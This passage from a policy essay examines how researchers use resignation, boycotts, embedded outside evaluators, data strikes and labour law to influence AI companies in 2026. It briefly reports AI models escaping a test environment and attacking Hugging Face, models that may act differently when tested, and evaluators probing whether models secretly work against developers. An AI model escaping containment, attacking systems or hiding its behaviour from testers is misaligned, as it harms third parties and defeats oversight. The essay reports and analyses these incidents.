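Gizmodo noted that Coxon credited timing. That summer, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres, which 64% of people in one poll did not want built rapidly. He also warns that posts can spread partly by luck, because people repeat what everyone else seems to believe.

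A single case cannot distinguish between these explanations, but public anger alone was probably not enough. Opposition to data centres was already becoming a majority view when Sharma resigned, yet his letter reached far fewer people. The escapes and the endorsements both set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones.

Coxon's warning was much vaguer than the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements. The journalist Ian Krietzberg said in Fortune (2026) that Coxon had exposed no specific wrongdoing and no private information about the companies' practices. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. His warning therefore gave regulators no broken rule to act on. However, Coxon and his colleagues showed that people building these models feared them, a fear that outsiders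 had often dismissed as marketing.

### What had changed by December

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei within hours, and Altman also promised access for evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

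| | Before Coxon resigned | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside companies | METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic had let in six METR staff, and OpenAI had agreements with four organisations |
| Slower development | Anthropic and Altman had each raised the idea, and OpenAI had said it would slow work on its Astra model | Both companies had released newer models |
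| US legislation | Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill | Sanders had unveiled the bill, but it had not become law |

Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and because of the Hugging Face attack. He did not give the resignation as a reason. People at AI companies were also already discussing a slowdown. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Anthropic had called in June for slowing or suspending development, and that Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Amodei had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement to the US government from staff at AI companies. His essay linked to the statement and borrowed its title phrase.

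The resignation may still have affected when Amodei published and how much he promised. His company was under intense criticism that week, and the day after his essay appeared he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". But the Hugging Face attack better explains the essay's content, since embedded evaluators could help detect such incidents. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' abilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

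Anthropic and OpenAI did give outside evaluators the promised access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it could not veto the METR team's reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in mid-November. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such access is one of the safety practices that a refusal might aim to win, and it burdens a company much less than postponing a model.

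It is much harder to tell whether either company slowed down. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on Astra over cybersecurity risks, but Nolan described Astra on 9 September as its most capable public model, so any delay was short. OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases do not prove that the chief executives broke their word, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and nobody outside the companies knows the original schedules. The evaluators now inside the companies may be able to tell whether work slowed.

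The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders was working on such a bill before Coxon resigned. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

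Coxon got the attention of politicians who were not already allies. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. But worried politicians still need a majority to pass a particular law. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) summarises an Axios report that executives at leading AI companies believed in October that Congress could not yet pass any regulation, and hoped to shape the rules Congress would want after a first catastrophe.

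### What the leavers had tried inside

On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the Chinese technology site Huxiu summarised. The eight had left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of AI, others opposed military work, and others thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. Most had known about the dangers when they joined, but they had since lost trust in the people running the companies.

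Kokotajlo had tried to change OpenAI from within. He said its leaders were good at listening to everyone and saying they agreed, but then did nothing. He compared the companies' reasoning to running up a debt, because they took risks now to gain power they promised to use well later. Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic, said that OpenAI's leaders emphasised the benefits of AI, while Anthropic's portrayed their competitors as irresponsible. Both arguments led to building more powerful models.

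Coxon made up his mind after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the following year. As he remembered it, some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and thought international cooperation even less likely. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders over whether the United States and China could negotiate an alternative to their race.

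David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety framework, described the company's practices in more detail in an essay for The Atlantic that October. He had also been responsible for the safety reports on 12 model releases. He criticised a culture of releasing models and fixing problems afterwards, and thought frontier developers should run like nuclear power stations, where a single human error cannot cause a disaster. He and his colleagues were so busy with one release after another that they had little time to consider fundamental changes. His account is stronger evidence than Coxon's about how the company worked, because few employees were better placed to improve its safety practices.

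These accounts come from people who gave up on their employers. Anyone who had persuaded a company to delay a release or add a test would have had less reason to leave, so the interviews probably make internal argument look less effective than it is. The former employees also seem to have argued mostly as individuals, so their failures are weak evidence of what a group could have achieved by threatening to resign together.

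### Leaving one at a time

People who leave separately give up influence they might have used together. If the 14 or so people who left OpenAI's safety work by August 2024 had threatened to resign on the same day, the company would have faced losing nearly half of its safety staff at once. They left one by one, and OpenAI had no single decision to reconsider. Like anyone who quits over safety, they may also have left a less cautious staff behind.

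Researchers who resign also lose access to information. Coxon said that staying in a lab was partly a way of coping with powerlessness, because you could at least watch the next model being trained. The field moves so fast that a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months, which gives reporters less reason to call. Each person can resign only once. Leike's warning reached millions of people in 2024, but OpenAI kept releasing more powerful models.

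Defenders of public resignation can reply that it makes later collective action easier. In Granovetter's model, people join a protest once enough others have, but employees cannot count colleagues who keep their fears to themselves. Coxon's departure prompted dozens of AI researchers to support him publicly, which showed others that they were not alone. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of getting through this safely, and that he expected many colleagues would too.

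Some former employees have also organised others or founded institutions. Kokotajlo helped organise the "right to warn" letter within weeks of leaving. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded AVERI, which wants to audit AI companies, because he thought they should not audit themselves. Embedded evaluators can do part of the auditing.

Employee signatures rose from 13 on the 2024 letter to 1,171 in a count on the July 2026 statement's website, and to more than 1,300 by September. But the later signers took a much smaller risk, because company leaders signed with them. The Hugging Face attack had also frightened many people who had paid little attention to the earlier resignations. Coxon left after the July statement, so his departure cannot have caused it. His departure may have had such an effect partly because more than 1,000 people had already signed.

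His colleagues' actions afterwards are a better test of whether he influenced them. Several current employees endorsed the Sanders bill under their own names, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill would stop much of their employers' work, so endorsing it takes more courage than signing a statement alongside the chief executive. But only a small number endorsed it, and they may have been ready to do so before September.

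Employees still had reasons to hesitate. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who say it punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). But staff who told CNN that AI would erode their bargaining power also had reason to act soon. The weeks after Coxon's resignation would have been a good time to circulate a conditional pledge, since many employees had just learned how many colleagues shared their fears, but no such pledge is known to have appeared.

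## Refusing collaboration, funding and data from outside the companies

Researchers outside AI companies can turn down joint projects and grants, decline to test the companies' models, or withhold data, all without giving up a salary. They risk less than employees who resign, but in most cases the company also loses less.

### A boycott that ended in five days

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A newspaper reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, began asking KAIST about it in early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. He had received no assurance by 4 April, when he published a letter signed by 56 researchers from 30 countries.

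The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their promise not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any project involving it. The boycott would last until KAIST's president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

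TRT World's *AI researchers end ban* reports that KAIST replied within hours. KAIST's president said the university had no intention of developing such weapons. Walsh kept up the boycott at first because he had been told the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. The signers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after the letter.

KAIST made a promise but kept the centre and its partner. If its president was right that KAIST had never planned such weapons, the boycott changed only what KAIST said in public. If Walsh's information was right, the boycott may have stopped real projects, but the signers could not check because they had not asked to inspect the work.

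In Cumming's terms, KAIST had very little to gain by refusing (a small G), because one statement from its president would satisfy the signers. The signers could also damage its standing, which depends on how foreign academics regard it and whether they will work with it. The timing helped too, because a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons opened on 9 April. The signers gave up only their dealings with one university, so their threat was easy to believe.

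### Refusing Google's money

Google was harder to influence. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper and the company's record on diversity. She said Google had fired her, while its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said she had offered to resign. VentureBeat (2020) reported that some computer scientists then refused to review Google's AI papers until the company changed its position.

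Google was the largest contributor to AI conferences, so a widespread refusal to review its papers could have hurt its researchers. But the main conferences hide authors' names from referees, so referees can't easily refuse only Google's papers. A refusal would also have hurt the papers' authors first, including some who had sided with Gebru.

Other researchers refused Google's money. Luke Stark, an assistant professor in Canada, had applied for a Google award of up to $60,000 because he thought the company was building an excellent ethical AI team. He declined the award in March 2021, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*. Times Higher Education reported that a leading conference on fairness in algorithms suspended Google as a sponsor after the company also forced out Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. In May three groups that support under-represented AI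 researchers said they would take no more money from Google. The Next Web reported that one of them, Queer in AI, had received $20,000 the previous year and another, Widening NLP, $15,000.

Turning down a grant saves the company money. Stark's award and those two grants total $95,000, about what Google's parent company took in every 16 seconds in 2020. Google lost some of the goodwill it had hoped to buy, and the people who refused had to find the money elsewhere.

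In February 2021 Google promised new procedures for sensitive departures and linked senior managers' reviews to diversity goals. These changes came before any of these funding refusals, so the refusals cannot have caused them, though the earlier protests may have. Google did not reinstate Gebru or Mitchell.

### Physicists and "Star Wars"

Physicists in the United States refused government money on a much larger scale in the 1980s. President Reagan wanted to spend $26 billion over five years on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space (Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985)). In the spring of 1985 its science office began recruiting academics. The office soon received about 3,000 inquiries and publicly described the response as overwhelming.

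Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois pledged neither to seek nor to accept funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative. They were trying to withhold credibility as well as work. David Mermin of Cornell told Physics Today that Congress would take every application as a scientific endorsement of the programme. The signers warned in the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that researchers who took part would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity".

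By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it, Physics Today reported. They included 57% of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments (Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*). A rival group in favour of SDI had around 90 scientists.

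Few boycott pledges have won over such a large share of a profession. It probably helped that many signers had never needed SDI money, and that people in a department could see which colleagues had signed. But the programme could do without most physicists if it found enough competent people in any relevant field, and it had received almost as many inquiries as the pledge had faculty signatures.

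Some of those people worked where the pledge had started. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes an electrical engineer at Cornell who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. Some opponents had wanted to ban the research from campus but dropped the idea. Cornell's vice-president for research told *Physics Today* that he thought they had come to see a ban as a dangerous precedent.

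Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who was worried about SDI, objected to pressing colleagues to refuse its funding. His article, *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, urged extreme caution. The objection is strongest where most of a department has signed, because a junior member who wants the funding may depend on those colleagues for promotion. A pledge needs some social pressure to hold, so its organisers can't avoid this problem entirely.

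Congress gave SDI about $2.8 billion for 1986, a quarter less than the administration had asked for but twice as much as in 1985. Congress was also worried about the deficit and arms control, so the pledge may have had little to do with the cut. The Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the government had spent around $30 billion, but work on ground-based missile defence continued under a new name.

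### What outside evaluators supply

AI companies now need the kind of credibility that the physicists withheld. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Before that, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may also come from models that a company uses only internally, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

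A company can hire staff to look for such problems, but it cannot assess itself independently. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report what they conclude. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Assess risks, with access like that of the company's own risk staff | METR's findings, less anything Anthropic redacts |
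| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, less confidential details |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | Check how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | An independent assessment |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for harmful behaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and test its monitoring | An assessment, subject to redaction and delay |
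| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study what happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

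METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, showed how much redaction matters. The report assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that Anthropic had redacted supporting evidence.

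METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for this kind of risk. A company that could veto reports might have blocked that finding.

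Readers and at least one parliament have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company declined on 4 December, citing competition. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The terms at OpenAI are tighter. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and thinks the four partners are well chosen.

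He also thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal chat system, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved.

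The outside evaluators also vary in how independent they are. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. At Anthropic, one of the other evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that also has a commercial partnership with the company.

### Could an evaluator walk away?

An outside evaluator that withdrew would deprive the company of a favourable or at least respectable independent opinion, but would not delay its next model. The harm to the company would depend on who noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably be embarrassed, because their chief executives have publicly promised to give evaluators access. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

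If one evaluator left, OpenAI would still have three others, and Anthropic would still have Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Either company could then recruit a less demanding replacement. If the strictest evaluators leave first, the public may get more reassuring reports even though the companies are no safer.

Walking out would also hurt the evaluator. METR acknowledges that companies give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research. It does have alternatives, because it works with several developers. For a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). If METR left one of them and stayed with the others, customers and governments could take that as a sign of a problem at the company it left.

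Evaluators can often achieve more by staying and describing what the company would not let them see than by refusing to work with it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement, and METR has a similar right at Anthropic. Evaluators who write "OpenAI declined to confirm this" in a report embarrass the company and keep their access. Without that right, an evaluator with a serious objection might have to choose between resigning and putting its name on a misleading report.

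Refusal is therefore most useful before an evaluator signs a contract or when a contract expires. The pilots at OpenAI are short (Transluce agreed to only six weeks), so the terms will soon be open to negotiation again. Library consortia likewise used the end of each contract to ask for more before signing again.

The evaluators could also agree on minimum terms, such as the right to speak to any employee or to have an outsider settle disputes over redactions, and refuse any contract that fell short. No such agreement is known. Because so few organisations can do this work, each would know if another broke the agreement, which makes free riding harder than in a pledge with thousands of signers. But the agreement would bind only the organisations that joined, so a company could still hire an ordinary consultancy, as long as customers and governments accepted the consultancy's opinion.

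### Strikes by people who supply data

In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen tested what would happen if users withheld their data from a company. Their paper, *Data Strikes*, used public datasets of up to 20 million film ratings from the website MovieLens. They removed a group of users' ratings, trained a recommendation system on the rest, and measured how good its suggestions were for everyone else. They repeated this with groups of different sizes and with groups of similar people, such as fans of one kind of film.

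The simulated strikes made recommendations worse, but small strikes did little damage because extra data brings diminishing returns. Strikers who kept using the service still brought it business. People who left took away both their business and their data, so a strike worked best alongside an ordinary boycott. When the strikers had similar tastes, the harm fell mainly on other people with those tastes.

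That study covered recommendation systems before ChatGPT existed, but diminishing returns apply to language models too. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that part of a model's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of training text. If a strike removed a tenth of the text, that part of the error would rise by about 3% (0.9^−0.28 ≈ 1.03). If it removed half, the rise would be about 21%. The formula treats all text as equally useful, so it understates the damage from losing rare kinds of text.

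### Who controls the data

Researchers control only some of the ways that developers obtain data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists the main ones: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, collecting records from the company's own products, licensing data, paying people to write or label material, and generating it with models. Nobody can withdraw a public dataset that a company has already copied, and the product records and generated data come from the company's customers and its own models.

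**Website owners can block crawlers.** *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains. Within a year, sites had restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most sites state their restrictions in a file that crawlers can ignore. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, which is harder to get around.

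Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained language models with and without text from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. The models' general knowledge hardly suffered, but their performance in biomedicine fell when the major publishers were left out. The models had 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The result still suggests that refusing to supply scientific text would hurt model performance more than refusing to supply text in general.

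**Publishers control most scientific text.** Wiley earned $40 million from licensing content to AI companies in the year to April 2025, up from $23 million the year before. Authors usually have no say in such deals unless the publisher offers one. Editors and authors could withhold their work until they got an opt-out, but their dispute would be with the publisher and would not directly affect an AI company.

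Open access makes refusal even harder. The licence that many funders require lets anyone reuse a paper as long as they credit its authors. Researchers who spent years campaigning for free access to papers have therefore also made it easier for AI companies to use them.

A developer may not need a licence to train on a book. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought and scanned without the authors' permission. He did not excuse its library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle that claim. Other courts may decide differently, but on this reasoning an author who refuses to license a book can't stop a developer from buying a copy and training on it.

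**Specialists control their own time.** Developers pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult questions, model answers and marking schemes. Mercor, a company that recruits such people, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $85 an hour on average, for a total of more than $1.5 million a day. That is about 17,600 hours of work a day, or some 35 minutes per contractor, so most of them must work only occasionally.

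A refusal by these contractors would be difficult to organise. They mostly work alone, often without knowing which developer will use their answers, and a recruiter can replace anyone who stops. Some of the work is also so large in scale that a few hundred people could withdraw without the company noticing. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported on a single arrangement that covered 133 million exchanges in 11 months, or about 400,000 a day.

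Specialists would have more power in a field where only a few hundred people in the world can write or check the material. Suppose a developer wanted problems in a branch of mathematics that only 200 people understood well enough, and 150 of them refused. The developer could offer more pay until some gave in, or rely on problems that a computer can check. The mathematicians would still have gained some leverage, because they could recognise one another, would know roughly how many had refused and, like evaluators, would be few enough to agree on terms.

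But specialists also help make models safer. A virologist who refuses all work for a developer will not write the questions that test whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Organisers could exempt safety testing from a refusal, but the exemption would be hard to police, because a developer can use many of the same questions to train the model.

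## What the law protects and how companies respond

A virologist who turns down work for an AI developer breaks no law, and neither does an employee who resigns. But some groups break competition law by agreeing to refuse together. Others act lawfully, but their employer can still lawfully dismiss everyone who took part.

### Employees who refuse together in the United States

Most American employees work "at will", which means either side can end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The main protection for groups comes from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Under Section 7, employees may act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven workers whom a company had dismissed for walking out of a freezing machine shop.

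The Act does not cover supervisors, whom it defines as people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. Directing AI agents does not make someone a supervisor. In NLRB v. Bell Aerospace (1974) the Court also excluded managers who make company policy. Someone like David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety framework, might fall into that group. A company may therefore be free to dismiss the people with the most influence over its safety rules for joining a protest, while the Act protects their junior colleagues.

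The law is less clear on whether it protects employees who protest about a danger to the public. The leading case is Eastex v. NLRB (1978). A union at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that opposed writing a ban on compulsory union membership into the state constitution and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company objected that neither subject concerned its relations with its staff. The Supreme Court sided with the union, even though the workers already earned more than the minimum. It held that employees may try to improve their position by appealing to legislators or the public, but that at some point the connection to their interests as employees becomes too weak for the law to protect them.

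Disputes in health care suggest roughly where that point lies. In 1980 a federal appeals court protected a nurse whom Misericordia Hospital had dismissed for helping to write a critical report to an accreditation body, because the complaints included understaffing. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, refused to protect nursing-home staff who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat, because it found they were worried about the patients and not their own working conditions.

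A petition to delay a model because it might help someone build a weapon looks more like the second case. Employees could strengthen their position by also asking for something that affects their own work, such as enough time and staff to finish the tests. Robinson's complaint that his colleagues were too busy with releases to think about anything else is partly about workload.

Employees who criticise the product in public take a further risk. In 2017 a federal appeals court let a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise dismiss workers over posters suggesting that customers might get sick from the food because staff had no paid sick leave. The workers had a genuine dispute over sick leave, but the court considered their attack on the food disloyal.

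The way employees refuse also affects their protection. A company may not dismiss staff for a lawful strike, but it may hire permanent replacements and take strikers back only when jobs open up. Employees who stay at work but refuse particular tasks usually lose protection, so Google could probably have dismissed the nine engineers who declined to build a security feature in 2018. Since 1939, courts have denied protection to workers who occupy their employer's premises. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

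A frontier developer that fires an organiser may not have to pay much, even if the employee wins the case. The usual remedy is reinstatement and lost pay, minus whatever the employee earned elsewhere in the meantime. A researcher on $1 million a year who found an equally well-paid job after two months would be owed about $167,000.

### When a joint refusal breaks competition law

Employees who strike for their own benefit have an exemption from American competition law. People who sell their services independently usually do not.

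In 1983 about 100 lawyers whom Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor clients stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The criminal courts could hardly run without them, and the city gave in within weeks. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices. The lawyers argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence, but the Court did not accept this as a justification.

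The Court had taken the opposite view of a civil rights boycott in NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982). Black residents of a Mississippi county had refused to buy from white merchants until local leaders met demands that included desegregation and the hiring of Black police officers. The merchants sued, and a state court awarded them more than $1 million. The Supreme Court reversed the award because the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott. The Court later explained in the lawyers' case that the Mississippi boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves, whereas the lawyers wanted higher pay.

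Academics who refuse to collaborate with an AI company until it admits outside evaluators look more like the Mississippi boycotters, because they are not asking for money. Evaluators who agreed to reject any contract below certain minimum terms would face more legal risk, especially if the terms included fees. Leaving fees out might not be enough to protect them. In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), the Court ruled against dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, even though the dentists said they were protecting patients from bad decisions. It would be safer for evaluators to publish a common standard and let each organisation decide separately whether to accept a contract that falls short.

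The specialists who write training questions for pay are mostly contractors, so an agreement to hold out for higher rates could break antitrust law. Their position improved a little in 2022, when a federal appeals court let jockeys use the antitrust exemption for employees even though they were contractors. Two competing developers that agreed to release models more slowly could also be accused of restricting supply, even if their reason was safety.

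### Reporting a danger and refusing to work on it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff at frontier developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

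SB 53 protects a report only if the employee makes it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The law also does not protect refusal, so an employee who reports a danger and then stops working on the model is protected only for the report.

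Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. This could matter because SB 53, another California law, requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An engineer who declined to help release a model before the company had run a test its framework required could argue that the release would break state law. The argument works only if the framework is specific, and the company decides how specific to make it.

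US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Like SB 53, the bill concerns reporting. It would protect staff across the country, including contractors, who report AI dangers or violations to regulators, Congress or their managers.

For a California employee who is not a supervisor, the position is roughly this:

| What the employee does | Can the company lawfully dismiss them for it? |
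|---|---|
| Strikes with colleagues over testing workloads | No, but it can hire permanent replacements |
| Joins a petition to delay a model only because it endangers the public | Probably |
| Stays at work but refuses one project | Usually, unless the work is illegal |
| Reports a catastrophic risk to the attorney general | No, if their job involves managing such risks |
| Gives confidential test results to a journalist | Usually |
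| Endorses a bill to pause AI development | No, because state law protects political activity |

### Strikes and refusals in Britain

Google DeepMind's staff in London work under different rules. Their unions can call a strike whether or not Google recognises them for bargaining.

A British employer can sue a union for organising a strike unless the strike is part of a "trade dispute", which must be wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, physical working conditions or the allocation of work. The union must also win a ballot of its members and give ten days' notice. If the strike meets these conditions, dismissing workers for taking part is unfair, and since February 2026 this protection has had no time limit. Workers who strike without their union's backing generally cannot claim unfair dismissal. DeepMind staff could not lawfully strike just to support Google employees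 in the United States, because their dispute has to be with their own employer.

A strike to end a military contract might therefore be unlawful. In BBC v. Hearn (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts. DeepMind staff have asked for something similar, a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. But in a 1982 case, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn just any quarrel into a trade dispute by demanding a contract term about it.

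British law gives more help to an individual who refuses to do something dangerous. It protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In Masiak v. City Restaurants (1999), an appeal tribunal applied this to a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, holding that "other persons" included the public. An AI researcher would find it hard to show that a model still in training posed an imminent danger, but might have a better case just before a release.

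### What leavers sign

Contracts affect how easily researchers can carry out a threat to leave. California does not enforce noncompete clauses, which stop people from working for a rival after they quit. American companies also cannot legally agree not to hire each other's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had made such agreements.

British courts enforce noncompetes if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to noncompetes of up to a year and paying them during that time. A year is a long time in AI research, so a DeepMind researcher in Britain has less leverage in threatening to join a competitor than a colleague in California.

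Confidentiality agreements are enforceable in both places and usually continue after the job ends. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law, but it does not protect disclosures to an evaluator or a friend at another company. Non-disparagement clauses, which ban criticism, are easier to challenge. OpenAI dropped its clauses in 2024 under public pressure, and California forbids employers from using them to hide unlawful conduct at work. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board also ruled against severance agreements that broadly silence former employees, though the Board's majority changes with the presidency and often overturns earlier rulings.

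### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

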